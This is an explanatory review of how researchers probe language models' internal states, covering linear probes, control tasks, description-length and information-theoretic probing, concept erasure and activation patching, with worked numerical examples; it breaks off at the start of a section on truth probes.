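# How language models encode knowledge across their layers: binary probes and representational geometry

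## What does it mean to say that a language model encodes a fact?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make a prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer. Whatever the model has learned about geography, people or grammar is somewhere in those numbers or in the fixed weights that produce them. Researchers look for this knowledge with two families of methods. A binary probe is a small classifier that takes the internal numbers as input and returns a yes or a no on one property, such as whether a statement is true. Geometric analyses treat each list of numbers as a point in space and measure the distances and directions between points and the clusters they form.

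Papers in this field often conclude that a model "encodes" a fact. The word covers at least four different claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the next. Following a single fact through a model makes the differences easier to see. The example here comes from *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026), which examines how four models answer 2,256 short factual questions. One of the questions is "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?", and the answer is Argentina.

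### From the question to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Uncommon names usually become several tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model then looks up each token's vector, an ordered list of numbers, so the question about Ponce enters the network as a sequence of vectors, one per token position.

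These vectors pass through a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B, one of Rana's models, has 32), and each layer has two working parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each position it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the vector already there. The feed-forward part, which most papers abbreviate to MLP, treats each position separately and adds a result of its own. For one position, then:

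vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Each attention and feed-forward part adds to the vector rather than replacing it. Apart from some rescaling, the vector at any layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything these parts have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information.

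A *state* is the vector at one token position after one layer, also called a hidden state, activation or residual stream vector. *Depth* is how far through the layers a state lies, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, so layer 16 of 32 has a depth of 0.5. A 20-token prompt produces 640 states in the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Many studies look at only a few of these, most often the ones at the last position of the prompt.

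Researchers focus on the last position because the model produces its answer there. After the final layer, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by comparing the state at that position with the token's output vector, then converts the scores into probabilities. If "Argentina", or its first fragment, has the highest probability, the model outputs it and runs again to produce the next token.

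At the input, though, the vector at the last position contains no information about Ponce. That information has to arrive through attention, the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Geva and colleagues gave an account of how this happens in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. In the early layers, feed-forward parts add many attributes of the person to the state at the last token of the name. Information about the relation (here, citizenship) travels to the last position. Attention heads, the parallel units within attention, then extract the matching attribute from the state at the name. The details vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that early attention contributes more than the feed-forward parts in models built on Qwen, a model family from Alibaba.

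### States as points and directions

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. A state has hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many to draw, but the arithmetic is the same. A *direction* in that space is a vector for which only the orientation matters. The *dot product* of a state and a direction multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. For the state (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), the dot product is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, which is how far the state extends along that direction. *Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, here 5 and 1, and gives 0.6. It ranges from −1 for opposite orientations to 1 for the same orientation, with 0 for perpendicular vectors, and does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

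Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that the dot product of a state with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present in the state. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis. They find support for a weak version, that some concepts have such directions, and substantial evidence against the strong version, that all do. The hypothesis concerns directions rather than individual entries of a state because nothing in the residual stream gives those entries a special role.

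### Interventions

Unlike reading a state, an *intervention* changes the model's computation during a run. Researchers then compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. They can copy a state from one run into another (activation patching), delete a direction from a state, block attention between two positions, or add a vector. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject's name in a window of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%.

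Rana added vectors. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Chile" to the question about Ponce. Take the average state, at some layer, of all the questions that the model answers with "Argentina", subtract the average for "Chile", and add the difference to the state at the last position:

new state = old state + (average for Argentina − average for Chile)

If the reply changes to "Argentina", the state at that layer affects the answer as predicted. It matters that the new reply is the predicted one, because a large enough push in any direction may change the reply. Rana's random pushes of the same length changed the reply in 14%–34% of cases late in the network, but gave the right answer in only 2%–4%.

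Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that a successful intervention shows that a component matters, but not what it does. After researchers disable an attention head, later parts of the network can partly compensate, so a small effect does not necessarily mean that the head had no role.

### Decodable, used, stored, said

These tools distinguish the four claims about Ponce's citizenship. Argentina is *decodable* from a state if an external probe fitted for the purpose can recover it from the numbers. It is *used* if changing its representation inside the model changes the output as predicted. It is *stored* if the model's weights hold it, so it is available without being in the prompt. It is *said* if the model gives it as the answer.

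People have most often confused the first two. Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers* that early probing work largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. Whether information is "decodable" also depends on the reader, meaning whatever is used to extract it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, gives the example of the signals that leave the retina. These contain the identity of the object in view, but not in a form that a simple linear reader can extract. In work on language models, the reader is usually linear (it relies on dot products), so a negative result does not rule out that the information is there in another form.

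A fact can easily be decodable, used and stated without being stored. If the sentence "Aníbal Ponce was a citizen of Argentina" comes before the question, a model that never saw his name in training can answer correctly by copying. Even without that sentence, the name gives some information about the answer. Rana built a reader that used only the spelling of the questions, with no language model, and it identified the models' answers in 11%–18% of cases, against 6%–8% for chance. A model might therefore correctly guess "Argentina" from the spelling of the name.

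The reverse, where a model stores a fact but fails to state it, seems to be common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact and had them supply the missing piece, either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 held 95%–98% of 2,150 facts in their weights, but they failed to recall 25%–33% of the facts when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Some of the gap probably comes from the strict standard for recall, which required a model to succeed on four questions, two of which gave the object and asked for the subject. Still, a model could well complete a biographical passage about Ponce with "Argentina" and get the direct question wrong.

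A model may store a fact that can't be decoded from its state at the name of the fact's subject. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2023), if the training data don't describe an entity in varied ways, a model can memorise the data without encoding the facts linearly in the states at the entity's name. The facts are then very hard to extract by questioning the model, if they can be extracted at all. A probe on such a model's state at "Ponce" would not find the fact, although the model could still reproduce the original sentence from its weights.

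There is fairly direct evidence that information can be decodable from a model's state without being used. In the earlier layers of the four models Rana studied, the model's eventual answer could already be decoded from the state at the last position in 20%–55% of cases. But moving the state towards the right answer in those layers corrected only 0%–1% of wrong answers, while the same kind of move near the end of the network corrected 83%–97%. Rana suggests, but hasn't tested, that the answer reaches the last position only midway through the network and overwrites what was there. If so, the early trace of "Argentina" is real but doesn't influence the reply.

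Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar gap in tiny two-layer models that they trained to close nested brackets, a task where the relevant variables have exact values. A probe could estimate how deeply nested each position was, but removing the probe's directions from the states barely affected performance. Cutting one attention link, from a closing bracket to its partner, lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. However, further experiments indicated that attention does use the decoded directions when it computes its weights. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, a 2026 paper on how models predict sequences from a hidden random process, reports a gap in OLMo-2-1B, an ordinary pretrained model. A probe recovered the ideal estimate of the process from the model's states, but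 replacing the states altogether failed to steer the output.

Fewer studies report a model using information that a probe can't decode well, perhaps because researchers tend to intervene where a probe has already succeeded. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a case in an image model that counts objects. When they copied the middle-layer state of one object from a picture with two objects into a picture with one, the model's count changed from one to two, although a linear probe could read the count from such states only poorly. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but copying the states had no effect. This result doesn't show whether language models behave the same way, but the definitions allow it.

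However, the claims are not wholly independent. If a model outputs "Argentina", the first token of that word can be decoded from the final state at the last position, because the model's output step is a linear reading of that state. Disagreement is possible about every earlier layer and every other position, so a claim that a model encodes a fact should specify the layer and position.

### Same probe score, different geometry

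Suppose a researcher records the states for four cities at two layers and labels each city by whether it is in Europe. The values here are invented, and each state has only two entries to keep the numbers readable.

| City | In Europe | Latitude | State in layer A | State in layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | yes | 60° N | (2, 0.1) | (2, 1.5) |
| Athens | yes | 38° N | (2, −0.1) | (2, −1.5) |
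| Anchorage | no | 61° N | (−2, −0.1) | (−2, 1.5) |
| San Francisco | no | 38° N | (−2, 0.1) | (−2, −1.5) |

A linear probe learns a direction and a cut-off from labelled examples. Here, the direction (1, 0) and a cut-off of 0 separate the two European cities from the other two. In both layers A and B, the dot products with this direction are 2 for the European cities and −2 for the others. The probe therefore scores 100% on both layers, so its accuracy does not distinguish them.

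The distances between the cities are not:

| Pair | Distance in layer A | Distance in layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo – Athens | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Anchorage – San Francisco | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Oslo – Anchorage | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Athens – San Francisco | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Oslo – San Francisco | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Athens – Anchorage | 4.0 | 5.0 |

In layer A the cities form two tight clusters, and Oslo and Athens are almost indistinguishable. In layer B they sit at the corners of a rectangle, with one side separating Europe from elsewhere and the other separating north from south. A second probe, for "north of 50 degrees", would score 100% on layer B but not on layer A, where no straight line separates Oslo and Anchorage from Athens and San Francisco. The researcher would have to think of latitude before training that probe, but the distances between cities show that layer B has a second axis even if nobody has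 named it. Baker and colleagues note that exact pairwise distances are enough to predict how well a linear reader can make any two-way split of the items.

Distances have their own weakness, because large differences between states obscure small ones. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that a probe could still recover phonetic information with non-trivial accuracy from the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, but that information accounted for a negligible share of the variation among the states. Someone who looked only at the overall arrangement could easily have missed it. The opposite mistake is to take a good probe score as a sign that the property organises the space. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) warns that the property may only correlate with another one that does. Neither table shows whether the model uses Europe or latitude for anything,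 and finding out would take an intervention.

### Why the work uses open-weight models

All of this requires access to the states, and interventions also require the ability to change them during a run. Researchers can do both with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Outsiders can mostly use the leading commercial models only by sending text and receiving text back. Calderon and colleagues defined encoding by behaviour because they wanted to include GPT-5 and Gemini 3, whose weights they could not access. Rana's four models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which is small by current standards, and Rana did not test whether larger models behave the same way.

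## What does a binary probe measure, and what can its score not show?

Researchers usually try a binary probe first when studying a model's states, because it needs only labelled examples and little computing. The technique goes back to *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes* (Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, 2016), which attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks. The classifiers read the states without changing the networks. Their accuracy rose from layer to layer, which suggested that the layers gradually rearrange an image until a linear classifier can identify what it shows. Research on language models uses almost the same design.

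### From labelled texts to a curve over layers

Suppose the property is whether a verb is in the past tense. The researcher collects sentences with each verb labeled 1 for past or 0 for anything else, runs them through the model, and records one state per verb at one layer. When the tokenizer splits a word into fragments, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses the state at the last fragment. For a property of a whole statement, researchers usually use the last position, because it is the only one that can attend to every word.

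Researchers then train the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, train on 80% and test on 20%. Li and Subramani set aside a further 10% to choose settings.

The most common probe is logistic regression. It turns a state x into a probability:

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w is a list of weights as long as the state, w·x is the dot product, and b is a single number that sets the cut-off. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

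−(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + (λ/2n) |w|²

where n is the number of examples and y is the label. The first part grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily.

A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation at all:

w = average "yes" state − average "no" state

b = −w · (midpoint between the two averages)

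It answers yes when w·x + b is above zero. In both cases w is the *probe direction*.

The score is either accuracy on the test examples or AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of scores against depth.

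### An example in two dimensions

Difference-of-means and logistic probes can give different results. In the invented example below, each state has two entries. The average state is (4, 3) for past-tense verbs and (2, 3) for the others, so the difference-of-means probe has w = (2, 0) and b = −6. A logistic probe with a light penalty learns a direction close to (1, −1), and the table uses w = (2, −2) and b = 0 for it.

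| State | Past tense | Difference-of-means score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | yes | −2 | 2 |
| (4, 3) | yes | 2 | 2 |
| (6, 5) | yes | 6 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | no | −6 | −2 |
| (2, 3) | no | −2 | −2 |
| (4, 5) | no | 2 | −2 |

The logistic probe classifies all six correctly, assigning a probability of 0.88 to the correct label each time. The difference-of-means probe classifies four correctly and has an AUROC of 0.78. We can also compare the probes on two held-out states, (5, 3) for a past-tense verb and (5, 6) for a verb that is not in the past tense. The logistic probe scores them 4 and −2, which are both correct. The difference-of-means probe scores both 4, so it misclassifies the second as past tense.

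The reason is that both groups are spread along the same diagonal, perhaps because of some other property of the verbs, such as how common they are. Logistic regression can tilt its direction to cancel that variation, whereas the difference of means doesn't adjust for it. But logistic regression isn't always the better choice, because the same flexibility lets it fit accidental patterns in the training data. Research on truth probes uses both methods.

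### What the curves look like in newer models

Li and Subramani ran the largest of the recent sweeps, on 25 models from BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, to Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. They probed words in six languages for their lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and their inflection, such as tense or number. Identifying the lemma involves thousands of classes rather than two. Linear probes identified it with an accuracy of 0.8–1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy fell with depth, in Turkish from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy for inflection stayed at 0.9–1.0 in all layers for most languages and was somewhat lower for Turkish.

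The 2025 text also claims that the lemma becomes "increasingly nonlinear" in later layers, but it reports contradictory evidence. One passage says that small neural-network probes outperform linear probes on lemmas, while another says that linear probes outperform them by 0.2 to 0.5. The abstract of Li and Subramani's 2026 version omits this claim and keeps the simpler one that lexical identity weakens with depth.

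Jin and colleagues probed nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on nine yes-or-no datasets. Probes for whether a statement puts a city in the right country improved sharply in the lower layers and approached perfect accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and never reliably exceeded 0.7. Jin and colleagues conclude that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers.

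That conclusion is partly circular, because Jin and colleagues class datasets as easy or complex largely by how early the probes succeed. They also measured difficulty by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct the questions directly, which gave a different ranking. The model got only 56% right on CommonClaim, a set of general-knowledge statements that they class as easy because its probe curve flattens early. It got 70% right on StrategyQA, which they class as complex. An early plateau may mean that the property is easy, or that the deeper layers never make it any more readable to the probe.

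Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, draws more cautious conclusions from such curves. The study used 215 prompts from 16 task categories and 128 probes across four instruction-tuned models. The probes could read some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, at earlier layers than others. But the exact order depended heavily on how Bouwens scaled the models' internal states before training the probes. The ranking from standardised states had a correlation of only 0.287 with the ranking from raw states, and only 0.101 with the ranking from states scaled to equal length. Bouwens therefore compares only early, middle and late layers.

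The best-known result of this type has raised similar doubts. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) found that BERT's layers handle language in the order of a traditional text-processing system: parts of speech first, then sentence structure, names, semantic roles and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual model, but also that information about parts of speech is spread over more layers than the peak suggests. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn used a probe that also took account of token position, training round and random seed. They found regularities stronger than the one with depth, and doubt that depth is the best way to explain BERT. In their sweep of newer models, Li and Subramani tested only the lowest step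 of this order and found no clear peak for inflection.

### A probe can learn the task itself

A high score on held-out data doesn't prove that the information was in the states, because the probe also trains on labels and may learn the task from them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on can simply learn that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb". The held-out data don't reveal this, because "walk" occurs there too.

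*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes testing a probe on a control task, which assigns each distinct word a random label and uses that label wherever the word appears. For example, "walk" might always be labelled an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

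They tried it on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers rather than a transformer. The second task in the table is to find the word that each word grammatically depends on.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
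| Grammatical dependency, neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The larger network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on parts of speech, and it could memorise almost any set of labels. On dependencies, it did slightly better with meaningless labels than with real ones. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the part-of-speech probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the usual way to restrain probes, mostly didn't help.

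Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

Control tasks have their own weakness, because low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the usual classifier with a prompt. In the paper's other tests, this method learned less of the task by itself than ordinary probes did, yet it scored 74.48% on a control task. The paper attributes this score to a faulty assumption behind control tasks, that random labels can be unrelated to the model's states. The states contain the word's identity, which determines its label. Barez and colleagues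 conclude from low selectivity only that one can't tell what the probe exploited.

Li and Subramani repeated the test on newer models. Selectivity was 0.4–0.6 for inflection in most languages but close to zero for lemmas. They conclude that models retrieve lemmas by memorisation, but the low score could also come from the test itself. A word nearly always determines its lemma, just as it determines its random label in the control task, so the two tasks are almost the same. The inflection result is more informative, and is good evidence that Hewitt and Liang's finding, that simple probes can be selective, holds beyond ELMo.

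Yes-or-no probes on whole prompts need a different control, because each prompt usually occurs only once and there may be no recurring words to memorise. The control has to reproduce whatever shortcut the data do offer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching will work with a given hidden state taken from a model's written-out reasoning. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than with shuffled labels for all 50 probes, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their scores.

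### How hard was the property to read?

A probe may reach the same accuracy on two layers even though it needs a simple rule and a few examples on one, and a complicated rule and thousands of examples on the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also measure the effort needed to reach that accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to him in as few bits as possible. If the states are clearly related to the labels, a probe can predict most of the labels, and she needs to send very little.

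In the simpler of their two methods, the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block costs the full price, which for yes-or-no labels is one bit each. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one, after which they retrain on everything sent so far. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block:

codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label, from a probe trained on the earlier blocks)

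The sum includes every label after the first block. A label adds 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, and 0.74 bits if the probe gave it 0.6.

For example, take 1,000 yes-or-no labels, of which the first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If a probe on one layer then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 labels take 137 bits, for a total of 237. If a probe on another layer gives the correct label a probability of only 0.6 for the next 400 labels and 0.9 for the last 500, the total is 100 + 295 + 76 = 471 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but encoding the labels takes about twice as many bits with the second layer.

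The second method, the *variational code*, counts the probe itself as part of the message:

codelength = bits to describe the probe's weights + bits to send the labels using the probe

A weight that needs less precision takes fewer bits to encode, and the method removes unnecessary units during training. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the two codes gave largely consistent results.

They tested both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's data and a large neural-network probe. At the word-embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random control labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random labels better. The online codelength gave the correct order, with 302 kilobits for the control and 173 for the real task. The variational code showed that the random labels required a larger probe. Starting from 1,000 units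 in each of two hidden layers, the probe kept 33 and 49 for the real labels, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Comparing the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in 8 of 10 probe settings, while comparing them by codelength never did. The ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed.

Voita and Titov then replaced the weights above the word embeddings with random ones. A part-of-speech probe on the first of these untrained layers still reached 95.7% accuracy, against 97.8% for the trained model, while the online codelength rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. The word embeddings were still the trained ones, which explains part of this accuracy. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat 95% accuracy as a sign of something the model has learned. These figures are for a model from 2018, but the online code only requires training an ordinary probe several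 times, so it is easy to apply to current models.

### What "present in a layer" can mean

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the usual aim of probing altogether. If a probe is supposed to measure how much information the states R contain about a property T, they argue, the natural quantity is the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

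H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before reading the state, which is one bit for an evenly split yes-or-no label. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after reading it. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but any probe's average error in bits is at least that large. If a probe's average error on an evenly split label is 0.3 bits, the states contain at least 0.7 bits of information about the label. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so by this reasoning the most accurate probe is always the best choice, however complex it is. On this view, it also makes no sense to ask whether the states encode the property or the probe has learned the task, since a probe can only learn the task if the information is there.

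A model computes its states from the text, and computation can't add information about its input (the data-processing inequality). So no layer contains more information about a property of the sentence than the sentence itself does. Under the mild assumption that no two sentences produce identical states, no layer contains less either, so the mutual information between the states and the property is the same at every layer.

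Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT's states with representations of the isolated word. BERT's states gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical dependencies, the estimate was higher in every language the researchers analysed, but by at most 12%. Most words belong to one part of speech wherever they occur, so a probe can do well without any context. Information in the word itself may also explain much of Li and Subramani's flat curve for inflection, since "walked" is recognisable as a past form before the first layer processes it.

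What does change with depth is how easily a given reader can extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined this in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. First fix a family of permitted readers, such as all linear probes:

usable information = lowest average error without the state − lowest average error with the state

Both errors are in bits, and both minimums are over the permitted readers only. Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if all readers are permitted, but a layer can increase it if readers are restricted. For the label "north of 50 degrees" in the four-cities example, the mutual information is 1 bit in both layers, but the linearly usable information is 0 bits in layer A and 1 bit in layer B. Statements such as "the model encodes latitude from layer 12" only make sense in terms of usable information, and they should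 specify the reader.

The advice to use the strongest probe has a further problem when the probe tests for factual knowledge. The word "Oslo" in principle already determines whether Oslo is in Europe, so a flexible probe trained on enough labelled cities could learn the answer for every one of them from the input alone. Its accuracy on those cities would not show whether the model had learned any geography. Testing on cities outside the training data removes most of this problem. If a probe trained on some cities correctly classifies others, and their spelling doesn't give away the answer, then the link between the new names and Europe probably comes from the model's weights.

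### Few examples, thousands of dimensions

A linear probe is simple in form but not necessarily weak. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many ways of labelling n points a flat boundary can separate. If the points are in d dimensions and have no special alignment, the number is

2 × [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d) ]

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. Four points on a plane have 16 possible yes-or-no labellings, and the formula gives 14. The two exceptions are those in which diagonally opposite points share a label, and the north–south labelling in layer A was one of them.

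When n is no larger than d + 1, the formula gives 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can perfectly fit any labelling of up to 4,097 such states, even a meaningless one, and half of all labellings of 8,194 states. Most studies of factual knowledge have fewer examples than that, so a perfect score on their training data is not evidence that the states encode the labelled property.

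Testing on held-out data guards against overfitting, because a probe that fits random labels scores about 50% on new examples, but the test set must be large enough. If a researcher trains on 172 of 215 prompts and tests on the other 43, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. The best of 32 layers would then score about 66% by chance alone if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting its score on another avoids this inflation. Repeating the entire procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, shows how high a top score chance can produce.

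The probe's direction is even less certain. With 172 training states of 4,096 entries each, one can change w along at least 3,924 independent directions without changing the probe's score on any training example. The penalty on large weights selects one of these solutions. Two equally accurate probes can therefore have quite different directions, which matters when researchers compare directions or use them for interventions.

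### Readable but not used

A probe can pass all these tests and still find something that has no influence on the model's output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense was the same in every example. Tense was therefore useless for the task, but probes could still read it from the models' states, largely because the pretrained word embeddings already contained it. In artificial tasks, probes detected a property with accuracy well above chance even when it varied independently of the answer.

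To test for use, researchers can delete the property from the states, which is called *concept erasure*. In *iterative null-space projection*, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), one trains a linear probe, removes its direction w from every state, and repeats with a new probe until none does better than chance. Each round computes

new x = x − (w·x / w·w) w

A single round of removal is often not enough. In the earlier verb example, removing the direction (1, −1) moves all six states onto the diagonal. The past-tense verbs still lie a little further out on average, and a new probe gets four of the six right. The second round removes the diagonal as well, which leaves every state at (0, 0) and erases all other information along with the property.

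LEACE, by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), avoids this. It relies on a theorem: no linear probe can do better than always giving the same answer exactly when the average "yes" state and the average "no" state are equal. LEACE therefore makes the two averages equal while changing the states as little as possible:

new x = x − [ v·(x − m) / v·d ] d

Here d is the difference between the two averages, m is the average of all states, and v is the inverse of the states' covariance matrix times d, which corrects d for how the entries of the states vary together. For the verbs, d is (2, 0), m is (3, 3) and v points along (1, −1).

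| Original state | Past tense | After one round of projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | yes | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| (4, 3) | yes | (3.5, 3.5) | (3, 3) |
| (6, 5) | yes | (5.5, 5.5) | (5, 5) |
| (0, 1) | no | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 3) | no | (2.5, 2.5) | (3, 3) |
| (4, 5) | no | (4.5, 4.5) | (5, 5) |

After LEACE the two groups coincide, and the variation along the diagonal, which had nothing to do with tense, is still there.

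*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) used the iterative method to test what BERT relies on when it predicts words. With the word left visible in the sentence, BERT predicted it correctly about 94% of the time. Probes could read a word's broad part of speech from BERT's states with roughly 92% accuracy, and whether the word started a phrase with roughly 85%. Erasing the part of speech reduced BERT's accuracy to about 62%, while erasing the start of a phrase made no difference. Across the properties tested, a high probe score did not predict that erasing the property would have a large effect on the model.

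The part-of-speech result would mean little without a control, because erasing part of speech removed 264 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's states, and any model may do worse after losing a third of its dimensions. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed 264 random directions, and accuracy fell only to about 90%. The result for grammatical dependencies was less clear. Erasing them reduced accuracy to about 7%, but this took 738 directions, and removing 738 random ones reduced accuracy to about 12%.

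A good random control should remove the same number of directions as the erasure and also change the states by the same distance. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of a state's squared length, while a probe direction may account for far more. Li and Subramani found that a single direction explains over 90% of the variation in the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, so any erasure that removes that direction changes the states greatly.

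Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on larger, newer models from the Pythia and first Llama families. Using LEACE to erase part of speech at the input to every layer hurt prediction much more than random erasure did, so that part of the older result seems to hold. Results from newer models, including the four that Rana studied, also support the general finding that readable information may go unused.

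Li and Subramani's own steering experiments are weaker evidence about whether the model uses the information a probe detects. They added vectors to the states to change the inflection, but checked whether a probe's prediction changed rather than the model's output. Even by this measure, steering worked less well in some strongly compressed middle layers where probe accuracy remained high.

A model may use a property even if erasing it doesn't change the model's output, because the methods above remove only what a linear probe can read, and the model's later layers are nonlinear. In layer A of the cities example, northern and southern cities had the same average state, so LEACE would change nothing, and a nonlinear function could still recover the latitude.

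An intervention can mislead even when it has the predicted effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when a single direction is patched from one run into another. Suppose a state has two entries. The first is 1 when some property is present and −1 when it isn't, but it has no effect on later layers. The second determines the output, but it is 0 in every normal run. A researcher patches the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a run with the property, where the state is (1, 0), into a run without it, where the state is (−1, 0). The difference between the states is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). The patch adds this component, so the new state is (0, 1) and the output changes. The patch has used an entry that varies with the property to activate one that is normally inactive, but the researcher could wrongly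 conclude that the model uses the property through the diagonal direction.

Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2, in a task about names and in factual recall. To test a direction, they split it into the part that affects later computation and the part that does not, then patch only the first. In the example, this patches only the second entry, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. Random directions of equal size would not have revealed the problem, because most have little effect either way.

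Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the conclusion in a reply. They showed that explanations most researchers would accept as correct can also count as illusions under this definition, and they attributed the cases in GPT-2 to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

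## Do truth probes find what the model takes to be true?

The best-known binary probes test for truth. Researchers train them on a model's internal states for statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". A probe that works on new statements might also reveal when a model outputs something that its own states represent as false. But researchers usually want to know what the model takes to be true, and the labels only record what is actually true. Many other properties of a sentence also tend to correlate with its truth, so a probe may detect those instead.

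### The first truth probes

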